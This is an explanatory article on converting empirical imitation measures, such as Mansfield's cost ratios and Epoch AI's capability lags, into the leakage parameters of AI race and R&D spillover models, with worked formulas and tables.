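# Translating empirical imitation estimates into leakage parameters of AI race models

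## What imitation studies measure and what race models need

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical account of developers, usually companies or countries, competing to build a powerful AI system first. Researchers use these models to study questions that nobody can settle by experiment, such as whether competition pushes developers to skimp on safety, how long a leading country could pause before a rival overtook it, and whether an agreement to slow down would hold. Some of the models contain a leakage parameter, meaning any number that sets how much of one developer's progress reaches a rival, or how fast. Progress can leak through published papers, staff who change employers, products that competitors buy and study, and theft.

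Empirical studies of imitation measure how much a copy costs relative to the original, how long a rival takes to catch up, and how often later work cites earlier work. Race models need a leakage parameter, which nobody observes directly, so these measurements have to be converted into one. The assumptions behind the conversion can change the parameter's value several-fold.

### Why leakage matters in a race

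*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a basic race model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by cutting safety. The enmity e measures how much each team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). When all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.6, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the lead is halved to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%.

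That model has no leakage. Teams draw their capabilities at random and keep them. But anyone applying it to a real race has to say where the lead comes from, and leakage is one thing that shrinks it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries. Each month, the follower progresses through its own research and through leakage, which is a fixed share of the capability gap between it and the leader. Gan sets that share at 10.6% a month and uses the model to estimate how long a leader could safely stop. Leakage shrinks as the gap narrows because there is less to copy, and a leader that halts with a six-month lead stays ahead for 12 months. A country whose rival secretly breaks an agreement to pause has the same 12 months to notice and restart. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, that time falls to 5.74 months by month 24.

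More leakage can look good or bad for the leader, depending on what the analyst holds fixed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, anything that narrows the lead makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, with the lead fixed at six months, a follower that has kept pace entirely through its own research needs six months to catch a leader that stops. If about 80% of the follower's progress came from leakage, it needs about 12 months, so the leader can pause for twice as long before being caught.

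An analyst wants the leakage parameter as well as the measured lead. The lead is the result of everything that happened in the race, including spending, talent, luck and leakage. A parameter is a rule for producing such results, and the analyst expects it to stay the same when other things change. The analyst needs that rule to work out what would happen if the leader halted, or if its security improved and leakage fell by half.

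### Three things researchers measure

The imitation cost ratio, k, is the imitator's cost of reaching a result divided by the innovator's cost of reaching it first. The classic figure comes from *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981). *R&D and Innovation* (Mansfield, 1984) summarises the work, with data on 48 product innovations in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitation cost averaged about 65% of innovation cost but varied a lot between products. Cost included applied research, prototypes, plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing.

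The imitation lag, L, is the time between when the leader reaches a result and when a rival matches it. It differs from the imitation time Mansfield measured, which runs from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the launch of its product and averaged about 70% of the innovator's time. A rival that starts a year after the leader's result and works for seven months has an imitation time of seven months but a lag of 19 months.

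Several studies estimate the lag in AI directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, compared Chinese and US models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It measured the lag on each day as the time since the leading US model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 into late 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at models whose weights anyone can download, and on December 3 put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking and other cyber skills. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* put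 the lag at roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones.

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI cautions that leading labs do not always release their most capable models, so its estimates may understate the true gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) builds this into a race model, in which a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag.

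A lag also differs from a gap, which is a distance in capability at one moment. In Epoch AI's comparison, the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 index points and by four months in the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes almost seven months. Much of the difference between seven months and four comes from Epoch's rule for treating two models as level. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag from four months to six.

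The last measure is the citation rate, which is how often later papers or patents cite a given piece of work, for instance in citations per paper per year. It records acknowledgement, so it misses the copying of unpublished methods and can include citations by labs that gained nothing from the work they cited.

### Three things a model may need

The spillover coefficient, β, is the fraction of a rival's research effort or results that counts as one's own. If β is 0.35 and the leader does 100 units of research, the follower advances as if it had done 35 extra units itself.

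The transferred share, λ, is the fraction of the capability gap that leakage closes. If the leader is at 10 on some capability scale and the follower is at 6, a λ of 0.5 moves the follower to 8. λ is defined per event, such as a publication or a leak, or per round in a round-based model, rather than per unit of time.

The catch-up rate, φ, is the fraction of the remaining gap that leakage closes per unit of time. Gan's δ of 10.6% a month is an example. With the same starting positions and a φ of 10% a month, leakage closes 0.4 points of the gap in the first month, and less in later months if the gap narrows.

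| Quantity | Symbol | Unit | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation cost ratio | k | none (cost divided by cost) | measurement |
| Imitation lag | L | months | measurement |
| Citation rate | – | citations per work per year | measurement |
| Spillover coefficient | β | none (share of a rival's research) | parameter |
| Transferred share | λ | none (share of the gap, per event or round) | parameter |
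| Catch-up rate | φ | share of the remaining gap per month | parameter |

Comparing units rules out the most basic mistakes, such as using a lag in months as a rate per month, or a count of citations as a share. But an estimate can have the same units as a model parameter and still measure a different quantity.

The reciprocal of a seven-month lag is one seventh, or about 14% per month, which has the units of φ. This is the correct value if the follower stays seven months behind and does no useful research of its own, because leakage then has to supply a full month of the leader's progress every month, which is a seventh of the gap. But a follower that started seven months late and works exactly as fast as the leader also stays seven months behind with no leakage, so φ is zero. The lag alone is consistent with both values and any value between them.

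They differ in the follower's independent progress, h, the speed at which it would advance with no leakage, relative to the leader's speed, g. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That makes equal speed look unlikely for those two firms, but it doesn't imply a tenfold difference in speed. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability, so a tenth of the compute would give about a third of the speed.

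### The running example, and why 35% does not leak

Suppose a leader spends 100 units on a result, and a rival matches it for 65 units seven months after the leader succeeds. Then k is 0.65 and L is seven months. This hypothetical case combines a cost ratio based on Mansfield's average with a lag based on Epoch's, but those averages come from different industries four decades apart, and neither source measured both cost and lag for the same result.

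The cost ratio compares the rival with the leader, but leakage is the difference between what the rival spent and what the same rival would have spent without the leak, which nobody observed. So if the leader spent 100 units and the rival spent 65, it doesn't follow that 35% of the leader's work leaked. If the rival is less experienced and would have needed 130 units working alone, leakage halved its cost. If chips had become cheaper in the meantime and it would have needed only 80, leakage saved it 15 units, or 19%. If it would have spent 65 anyway, leakage saved it nothing.

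The make-up of the cost also matters. Mansfield's definition includes factories and marketing, which an imitator has to pay for however much it knows about the product. Suppose the leader spent 60 of its 100 units on these and 40 on research. If the rival also spent 60 on factories and marketing, its other 5 units went on research, and it avoided 88% of the leader's research cost. In AI, the computing power for a final training run might correspond to the factory.

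The 35% saving is a percentage of the leader's cost, which may differ from the percentage of the capability gap that leaked. Suppose the first half of the distance to the result cost the leader 35 units and the harder second half cost 65. A leak that handed over the first half would save 35 units but close 50% of the gap, so the transferred share would be 0.5. The saving also doesn't show when the leak happened. If 35% of the gap leaked evenly over seven months, the rate would be 5% of the original gap per month, but the whole 35% could have leaked on the day the leader published.

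"35% leaks" is right, at least for β, if four assumptions hold: the rival alone would have needed the same 100 units; knowledge can replace any part of the cost; one unit of the leader's research saves the rival exactly β units of its own; and all of the saving came from the leader, not from public science or falling prices. An analyst may be willing to defend all four, but they come from outside the data.

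### The order of work

Before turning to the data, the analyst identifies which parameter the race model uses, because a cost ratio converts fairly naturally to β but is of little help in estimating φ. The analyst then converts the measurement to that parameter with a formula that makes each assumption explicit.

A conversion often leaves more than one unknown, as the lag did with φ and h, so modellers have to fit the unknowns together. They do this by calibration, which means choosing parameters so that the model's output matches measured quantities. The summaries of data that the model has to match, such as a mean lag, are called moments. A parameter is identified if, given the model, the data allow only one value for it. One lag cannot identify two unknowns, so Gan used two targets, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, to fit the follower's own research speed and its catch-up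 rate. Both targets are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan labels the resulting share of progress due to leakage "Model implied, not directly measured".

Much of the evidence on imitation comes from drugs, chemicals and machinery, so an analyst who has an estimate still has to judge whether it applies to frontier AI. The race model also needs a separate term for rivals that steal an AI model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), because Mansfield counted only legal imitation.

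It makes sense to set a range only after the earlier steps, because each one adds to the uncertainty. The final step is to run the race model across the range and see whether its conclusion changes. Gan illustrates how sensitive these numbers can be. In a simplified version of the model, with the catch-up time held at 12 months, a lead of four months implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from leakage, compared with 80% for a lead of six months and 58% for a lead of eight months.

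## Choosing the leakage parameter a race model uses

A leakage value that suits one model can be badly wrong in another, because models differ in what leaks and how. Economists put leakage into models of competing firms decades before anyone modelled an AI race. In some of those models a firm benefits from its rival's spending, in others it benefits from its rival's results, and in others leakage gives a firm that has fallen behind an extra chance of drawing level. AI race models add a leader that deliberately shares knowledge, and leakage that grows with the gap between competitors.

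### Leakage of spending and of results

Suppose two firms do research to lower the cost of making their products. Firm 1 spends x₁, firm 2 spends x₂, and a function f turns spending into savings on each unit they make. Returns diminish, so doubling the spending less than doubles the savings. If spending leaks, firm 1's saving is

f(x₁ + βx₂)

where β is the spillover coefficient. Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, let spending leak in this way, and Kamien, Muller and Zang did the same in 1992 to study joint research ventures. If results leak instead, firm 1's saving is

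f(x₁) + βf(x₂)

A fraction β of the saving from firm 2's discoveries also reaches firm 1. In this version the two firms' discoveries never overlap, so the same β gives a different saving than in the other version. In both versions the leak is immediate, runs in both directions at the same rate, and costs the recipient nothing.

The best-known model with leaking results is in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Firm 1's unit cost is A − x₁ − βx₂, where A is the cost before any research and x₁ and x₂ now stand for the cost reductions that each firm's own research achieves. A reduction of x costs γx²/2, so doubling the reduction quadruples its cost. In a footnote, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that β could reflect a firm's ability to imitate a rival's invention for less than it would cost to invent it independently, which is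 close to what Mansfield measured. They had no data on β and did not try to estimate it. Instead, they looked for the values at which their conclusions change, and found that firms that coordinate their research do more of it than firms acting alone if β is above 0.5, and less if it is below.

Leakage also changes how much research firms choose to do. In the version without coordination, each firm's research comes to

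(a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

where a and b describe demand for the product. Setting β to 1 gives exactly half the research of setting it to 0, whatever the other values. Each firm's costs still fall by the same amount, because it gets half the reduction from its own work and half from its rival's. An analyst who raised β from 0 to 1 and held research fixed would conclude that leakage doubles the reduction, when in the full model it adds nothing. AI developers may respond differently, since these firms do research only for the profit on what they sell, and a government that fears losing a race might spend more when its work leaks.

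In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin wrote that β should be higher for generic research than for applied development, and higher for research on standardised products than on specialised ones. Firms in a cooperative agreement should also leak more to each other than to outsiders, with β reaching 1 if their laboratories share everything and make full use of it. A single β for an AI race is therefore an average over many kinds of work, and it could change if developers published less, even if nothing else changed.

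The choice between the two versions can decide a policy question by itself. Dakhlia, Menezes and Temimi (2004), in *The Role of R&D Technology in Asymmetric Research Joint Ventures*, asked how to divide a fixed research budget between two laboratories to make a given quantity of goods at the lowest cost. If spending leaks, all the money should go to one laboratory, because money spent at the other counts only in part. If results leak and β is large enough, funding both is better, because each laboratory can make its own cheap early discoveries. An analyst asking whether countries should merge their AI projects could therefore get either answer without changing β. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, concluded that the two versions differ fundamentally and doubted that the results version is valid when spillovers are large.

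### An extra chance of drawing level

Neither version says how far apart the firms are. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, built a model in which the gap matters. Two firms compete in each industry, and a firm that is behind must draw level before it can take the lead. It does so at random, at the rate

x + m

where x is its own research effort and m measures how easy imitation is. (The paper's letter for m is h.) If x and m are both 0.05 a month, the laggard has roughly a 10% chance of catching up in any given month and waits 10 months on average. Without imitation it would wait 20.

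One success closes the whole gap, whether the laggard was one step behind or ten. A version in which catching up costs more when the gap is wider gave similar results for growth across an economy. But in a race, it matters a great deal whether a rival two years behind can draw level in a single month. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give one reason in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that compete over risky technologies. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leak that closes the whole gap could therefore trigger a deployment that a leak closing 90% of it would not.

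For their main results, Aghion and colleagues raised m from zero instead of fixing it at a measured value. They found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because firms draw level more often, and level firms work hardest as each tries to get ahead of the other. A lot of imitation slows growth, eventually towards zero, because no lead lasts long enough to be worth the research. Leakage can therefore raise or lower research in this model, whereas d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's firms do half as much research under full leakage as under none. Before changing a leakage parameter, an analyst should check whether the leader's speed in the model can respond to it.

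### How a lead buys safety

The safety result of Armstrong and colleagues takes the lead, Δ, as given. With two teams its derivation is short.

A team that wins with safety level s builds a working AI, worth 1 to it, with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster, worth 0, so its expected value from winning is s. If the other team wins with a working AI, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A follower that lets a leader win with safety level s₁ therefore has an expected value of s₁(1 − e).

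To win instead, the follower needs the higher score, and scores are capability minus safety. It starts Δ behind on capability, so it must cut its safety to just below s₁ − Δ, and that is the most it can then expect. It has no reason to do so if

s₁ − Δ ≤ s₁(1 − e)

which simplifies to s₁ ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to undercut it, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Its safety level is min(1, Δ/e).

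With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it fights, it must drop its safety below 0.3, and its expected payoff is then less than 0.3.

An analyst who wants to add leakage has to apply it to Δ before the teams choose their safety levels, for example by using a transferred share λ to cut the lead to (1 − λ)Δ. Expressing the lead in the model's units is harder. Because a team's score is c − s, one unit of capability raises the score as much as going from complete safety to none. A lead in months has to be converted into these units, and no imitation study measures the conversion rate. If a developer could gain ten months by dropping every precaution, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.3, and with an enmity of 1 the risk of disaster is 70%. If dropping every precaution would gain it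 only three months, the same lead is a Δ of 1 and the leader takes no risk.

### Leaked information and shared knowledge

A rival can learn how far ahead the leader is without getting any closer to it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster even if no capability is transferred. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, and a 67% risk if every team knows both capabilities. The risk is higher in the second case because a team that sees a close rival behind it has a reason to cut safety.

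*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines this more generally, for states that trade safety against performance as they race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owner, or public. Revealing capabilities can raise risk, because states that turn out to be close have more reason to cut corners on safety, but it can also lower risk, because a state that discovers it is far behind may give up the prize. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the higher score always wins, so it is at the dangerous end of that range.

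None of this is leakage in the sense of β, λ or φ. The delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* between building a capability and revealing it is also an information parameter, and the same paper describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh of how quickly two firms can monitor each other. Espionage can change both what a country knows about a rival, as when a spy copies test scores, and what the country can build, as when a spy copies training code. An analyst with evidence of spying needs to know which of these effects the model's parameter represents.

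Other work mentions theft without giving it a parameter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a payoff table in which a country that races alone gets 3 points, the same as it would get if neither country raced, and its rival gets 0. The paper warns in a footnote that spies could erase a substantial part of a leader's advantage even without stealing a model's weights. That is a claim about λ, but the table has no parameter for it, so an analyst would have to redo the payoffs by hand.

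Leakage can also be deliberate. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, model two states that build up discoveries one at a time on the way to a transformative AI. In each period a state decides whether to do research, and if it does, it has a fixed chance of a discovery. Whichever state is ahead then chooses how many units of knowledge, T, to give the other. The laggard begins the next period with

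its old stock + its own discovery + T

The follower pays nothing to absorb the technology that leaks from the leader. It also avoids the accident risk of using a technology for the first time, because the leader has already tried it.

Stafford and Trager use this to study a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that give up nuclear weapons. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it passes on an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. The size of the gap can determine whether the bargain holds. In one of their examples, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge. They chose the example's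 numbers, including a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, to show that this could happen.

No fixed transferred share reproduces this arrangement. If the gap is two, the leader's next discovery widens it to three and the gift closes a third of it. If the gap is nine, the discovery widens it to ten and the gift closes a tenth. More importantly, the leader chooses T and can set it to zero. Some of the leakage in any measured AI lag is also voluntary, since developers choose to publish papers and release weights. An analyst who wants to know what happens if a leader becomes secretive has to separate voluntary leakage from leakage the leader can't stop.

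### Leakage as a share of the gap

Leaving out the terms that let research speed up over time, the equation in Gan's model is

follower's speed = h + φG

where h is the follower's independent progress, φ is the catch-up rate and G is the gap. (Gan writes a and δ for h and φ.) Leakage runs only from leader to follower, and it stops when the follower draws level.

If the leader moves at a steady speed g that is faster than h, the gap settles at (g − h)/φ. Suppose the leader advances one unit a month, the follower would manage 0.2 alone, and φ is 13.3% a month. The gap settles at 0.8/0.133, or six units, which is a six-month lead. If the leader then halts, the follower needs

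ln(1 + φG/h) / φ

months to catch up, which is about 12. The follower covers the last stretch mostly at its own speed. A leader that only slows down keeps its place as long as it moves at least as fast as h, but every reduction in the gap also reduces the time it could later afford to stop.

In the full version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts at −0.058, when the leader reaches 0. Multiplying that gap by the catch-up rate of 10.6% gives 0.0062 of progress a month from leakage. The follower's own research adds 0.0014 a month, so leakage supplies 81% of its progress at that point.

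Under Gan's fitted values, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. In Gan's model, a quarter of the research compute gives half the speed, so if compute were the only difference between the two countries, the follower would have less than 2% of the leader's compute. An analyst who thinks the follower has more than that, and uses it as productively as the leader, should assume more independent progress and less leakage for the same six-month lag. The follower would then catch a halted leader sooner. In the extreme case where the follower has as much compute as the leader, Gan finds that catching up takes 4.4 months instead of 12.

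In this model, the follower copies the leader's capability but not its knowledge about safety. The follower builds up that knowledge itself, at half the leader's rate, which Gan assumes without evidence. Copying therefore brings it closer to dangerous systems without making it any better at handling them. In Stafford and Trager's model, what the leader gives the follower has already been tested. The same amount of leakage could therefore raise the risk of disaster in Gan's model and lower it in Stafford and Trager's.

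Gan's catch-up rate φ closes the gap gradually, while the imitation rate m of Aghion and colleagues closes it all at once at a random time, but equal rates leave the same gap on average. Suppose the leader has halted and the follower does no research of its own. With a φ of 10.6% a month, 28% of the gap is left after a year. With an m of 0.106 a month, there is a 28% chance that the whole gap is left and a 72% chance that none of it is. The follower never quite draws level under the first rule, but draws level after about nine months on average under the second. A model of how long a leader can pause therefore needs the right rule, which can't be identified from a mean lag. The spread of lags can help, because random catch-up leaves some rivals level within weeks and others years behind.

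Gan's 10.6% is the only number in these AI race models that represents leakage in a real race, and it comes from scenario writers' judgement. The economic models have equations that could use estimates from an imitation study more directly, but those models were mostly meant to explore what happens at different parameter values.

### Which measurement suits which parameter

| Parameter | Closest measurement | What the analyst must add |
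|---|---|---|
| Share of a rival's spending (β) | Imitation cost ratio, for research costs only | What the rival would have spent alone |
| Share of a rival's results (β) | Imitation cost ratio, for research costs only | The same, and how fast returns to research diminish |
| A separate β for each pair of developers | Citation rates between them | How much knowledge a citation represents |
| Extra chance of drawing level (m) | Spread of imitation lags over many results | The rival's chance of getting there alone |
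| Transferred share (λ) | Gap just before and just after a publication or leak | Progress the follower would have made anyway |
| Catch-up rate (φ) | Imitation lag | The follower's independent progress |
| Amount the leader chooses to share (T) | None; the terms of an agreement set it | The leader's reasons for sharing |
| Lead in a model without leakage (Δ) | Capability gap | How much speed a developer gains by cutting safety |

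A model's documentation may call any of these "spillover" or "diffusion", so the analyst has to identify the parameter from the equations.

The direction of leakage is usually easy to find, but it is also easily overlooked. Suppose a leader does 100 units of research, a follower does 50, and β is 0.35. If research leaks only to the follower, the follower has the equivalent of 85 units and the leader is 18% ahead. If it leaks both ways, the leader has the equivalent of 117.5 units and is 38% ahead. Models can also give each firm its own rate. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* (Atallah, 2005) does this, and it seems sensible for a race between a developer that publishes and one that doesn't. Under Gan's rule, a follower that secretly works through a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but it then has nobody to copy and slows to its own pace. The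 leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6.

The choice also depends on when leakage occurs in the model. If the leader makes no progress, a leak that closes half the gap once a year and a continuous catch-up rate of 5.8% a month leave the same gap at the end of the year. After six months, however, the annual leak has closed none of the gap, while continuous catch-up has closed 29%. This difference matters little over a decade but a lot if the race might end within a year.

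The analyst should also account for the follower's cost of absorbing a leak, which all the leakage equations above set to zero. A follower that does no research would still receive its share of the leader's spending or close 10.6% of the gap each month, depending on the equation. This is hard to reconcile with Mansfield's average cost ratio of 65%. To use such a figure in a model with free leakage, the analyst must count the imitator's spending as part of its own research and make sure that the model doesn't count the resulting progress again as leakage. The alternative is to let β rise with the follower's own research, so that a developer with few skilled staff learns little from a paper that a strong one could use the next day. This is more realistic but adds another unknown.

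Whether leakage depends on the gap matters most when the leader stops. The follower in the earlier example would manage 0.2 units a month alone and keeps pace six months behind a leader moving at one unit a month, so it gets 0.8 units a month from leakage. If leakage is 80% of the leader's current progress, it drops to zero when the leader halts, and the follower needs 30 months to cover the six units. If leakage is 13.3% of the gap, it shrinks gradually as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months. Both versions match the same lag and the same share of progress from leakage. For a pause, the gap version seems closer to the truth, because the follower can still learn from the leader's papers, products and former employees after the leader stops.

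## Turning an imitation cost ratio into a spillover coefficient

To convert a cost ratio into β, an analyst calculates what a follower would have to spend to match the leader at each value of β, then picks the value that gives the measured ratio. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which version of leakage the race model uses and whether the two costs cover the same things.

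### The two basic conversions

Suppose the leader spends R on research and gets a result f(R). The follower spends x, is exactly as good at research, starts from nothing and has to match the leader's result. If spending leaks, it succeeds when

f(x + βR) = f(R)

This requires x + βR = R, so the follower spends (1 − β)R. The cost ratio k is x/R, which gives

β = 1 − k

With a k of 0.65, β is 0.35. This result doesn't depend on the function f, so the analyst doesn't need to know how fast returns to research diminish.

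If results leak, the follower needs

f(x) + βf(R) = f(R)

so its own research has to supply a fraction 1 − β of the leader's result. The cost of that fraction does depend on how fast returns diminish. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research cost rises with the square of the result, so 80% of the result costs only 64% as much. The ratio is then k = (1 − β)², and

β = 1 − √k

When the imitation cost ratio k is 0.65, the spillover coefficient β is 0.19. A leak of 0.19 is enough to save 35% of the cost because the follower skips the last part of the research, which is the most expensive.

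Having cost rise with the square of results is a modelling choice. If cost rose in proportion to results, β would be 0.35 again, and if it rose with the cube, β would be 0.13. Gan makes an equivalent assumption to the square rule, that a quarter of the research compute gives half the speed.

An analyst who uses a β calculated for one version of the model in the other changes the follower's costs without noticing. The study measured the follower's cost at 65% of the leader's, but a β of 0.35 makes it 42% in the version where results leak, and a β of 0.19 makes it 81% in the version where spending leaks.

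### Why the two versions still disagree

Using 0.35 in one version and 0.19 in the other gives the follower the same cost in both, but the two versions can still lead to different conclusions. Amir compared them in detail and found that they conflict fully or partly on key conclusions and policy advice. The objection to the results version is that when spillovers are large, the two firms' combined research has increasing returns, even though each firm's own research has diminishing returns.

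For example, if two laboratories each spend 1 unit, the square rule gives each a result of 1 from its own work. If a fraction β of each laboratory's results leaks to the other, each ends up with 1 + β. A single laboratory with the whole budget of 2 would get √2, or about 1.41. So if β is above about 0.41, each of the two laboratories does better than the single laboratory would. At full leakage each gets 2, which would cost a single laboratory 4 units.

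*On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D* (2008) uses this comparison as a test. In a sensible model, one laboratory should do at least as well as two leaky ones on the same budget. The spending version broadly passes. In the example, each leaky laboratory has the equivalent of 1 + β units of spending, which is never more than the single laboratory's 2. The results version generally fails when returns to research diminish, unless the modeller restricts the size of the spillover or the shape of the cost function.

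One can question the test, since two teams that try different ideas may discover more than one team with twice the money, and the results version does treat the two firms' discoveries as never overlapping. But a model in which leakage alone doubles the value of a research budget needs some evidence. In a 1998 working paper, *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers*, Amir called the results version invalid for large spillovers. He softened this to "questionable" in the published article.

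Under the square rule, a β of 0.41 corresponds to a cost ratio of 0.34. An analyst who measures a lower ratio and applies 1 − √k will get a β above 0.41, at which the model fails the test. The model passes in the running example, where β is 0.19.

Amir also found that the two versions give the same outcomes if the modeller adjusts the cost function of the results version. For two firms that spend the same amount under the square rule, multiplying research costs by 1 + β is enough. A leader and a cheap copier spend different amounts, so this fix doesn't carry over directly to a race. An analyst who switches versions has to recalibrate research costs as well as β. When either version can be used, the spending version seems the better default, since it needs no assumption about returns and gives sensible results at every value of β.

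### When capability grows with the logarithm of effort

Both conversions assume the follower starts from nothing, but real followers have usually done some research already. A race model may also make capability grow with the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of capability. The natural parameter is then the transferred share λ.

Set the leader's total effort at 1 and the follower's prior effort at r. The follower's capability is ln r, the leader's is ln 1 = 0, and the gap between them is −ln r. If leakage closes a share λ of the gap, the follower moves up to

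(1 − λ) ln r

which is the capability it would have had after an effort of r^(1−λ). It still has to pay for the rest, 1 − r^(1−λ). Without leakage it would have paid 1 − r. The cost ratio is therefore

k = (1 − r^(1−λ)) / (1 − r)

and solving for the transferred share gives

λ = 1 − ln(1 − k(1 − r)) / ln r

Suppose the leader has done 100 units of work and the follower 10, so r is 0.1. If k is 0.65, λ is about 0.62. The leak brings the follower to the level it would have reached with 41.5 units of work. It must still do the remaining 58.5, which is 65% of the 90 it would have needed to catch up alone. λ would be about 0.78 if the follower had done only 1 unit, and close to 0.35 if it had done nearly as much as the leader.

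These shares are higher than either value of β because the leak hands over the cheap early part of the climb.

That depends on the leak coming first. Suppose the follower with 10 units gets the same amount of capability from the leader at the end instead. It works its way up to 24 units, and the leak takes it to 100. It has spent 14 units instead of 58.5, and k is 0.16. A cost ratio is therefore a weak guide to λ unless we also know when the follower learned things.

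The formula's denominator is the leader's cost of getting from the follower's starting point to the result. If the measured cost instead includes everything the leader ever spent, the ratio becomes k = 1 − r^(1−λ), and with r = 0.1 the transferred share falls from 0.62 to 0.54.

Company accounts give a rough idea of r. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) spent $141 million and $216 million in 12-month periods ending in 2025. If we used the ratios of their spending to OpenAI's as r, it would be 0.03 or 0.04, and with a k of 0.65, λ would be about 0.7. But r should count all past work, and a single year's spending may be a poor proxy for that.

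The conversions give these values for a range of cost ratios:

| Cost ratio k | β, spending leaks | β, results leak (square rule) | λ, r = 0.1 | λ, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What Mansfield and colleagues measured

The ratio of 0.65 comes from a study of 48 products in four industries. Mansfield and colleagues chose firms more or less at random from the major companies in those industries in the northeastern United States, then picked the products from those the firms had recently introduced. The innovating firms supplied the cost and duration of the original work. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, so the imitation costs for those reflect actual experience. Nobody had yet copied the other 14, so the innovating firms estimated what a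 copy would cost.

Cost ratios varied widely around the average. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that for about half the products the ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. If spending leaks, those limits correspond to β values of 0.60 and 0.10, so about half the products lie outside a sixfold range. Imitation time ratios varied even more, with about half below 0.40 or above 1.00. Products that were expensive to copy also tended to be slow to copy.

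Mansfield attributes much of the variation in imitation cost ratios to three factors: the share of the innovation's cost that went on research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. The last two concern regulation and law, which affect the cost of a copy without changing how much the imitator knows.

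With a spread this wide, it matters whether the analyst averages the ratios before or after converting them. Suppose half the products have a ratio of 0.40 and half have 0.90, for an average of 0.65. If spending leaks, the order makes no difference because the conversion, 1 − k, is linear. With the logarithmic rule and an r of 0.1, converting the average gives a λ of 0.62, while converting each ratio and then averaging gives 0.54, which is the average leak. Where a study publishes figures for each product, the analyst should convert those before averaging.

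### When the copy costs as much as the original

For about one in seven of Mansfield's 48 products, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, so the formulas give a β of zero or less. A negative β would mean that the leader's research reduces the follower's progress, which most race models don't allow.

The copies weren't better products. Mansfield attributes the high cost in a substantial share of these cases to the innovator's technological edge, often know-how from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals can't easily acquire it, at least for a while. So the imitator had less expertise, and it would have spent even more without the innovator's example.

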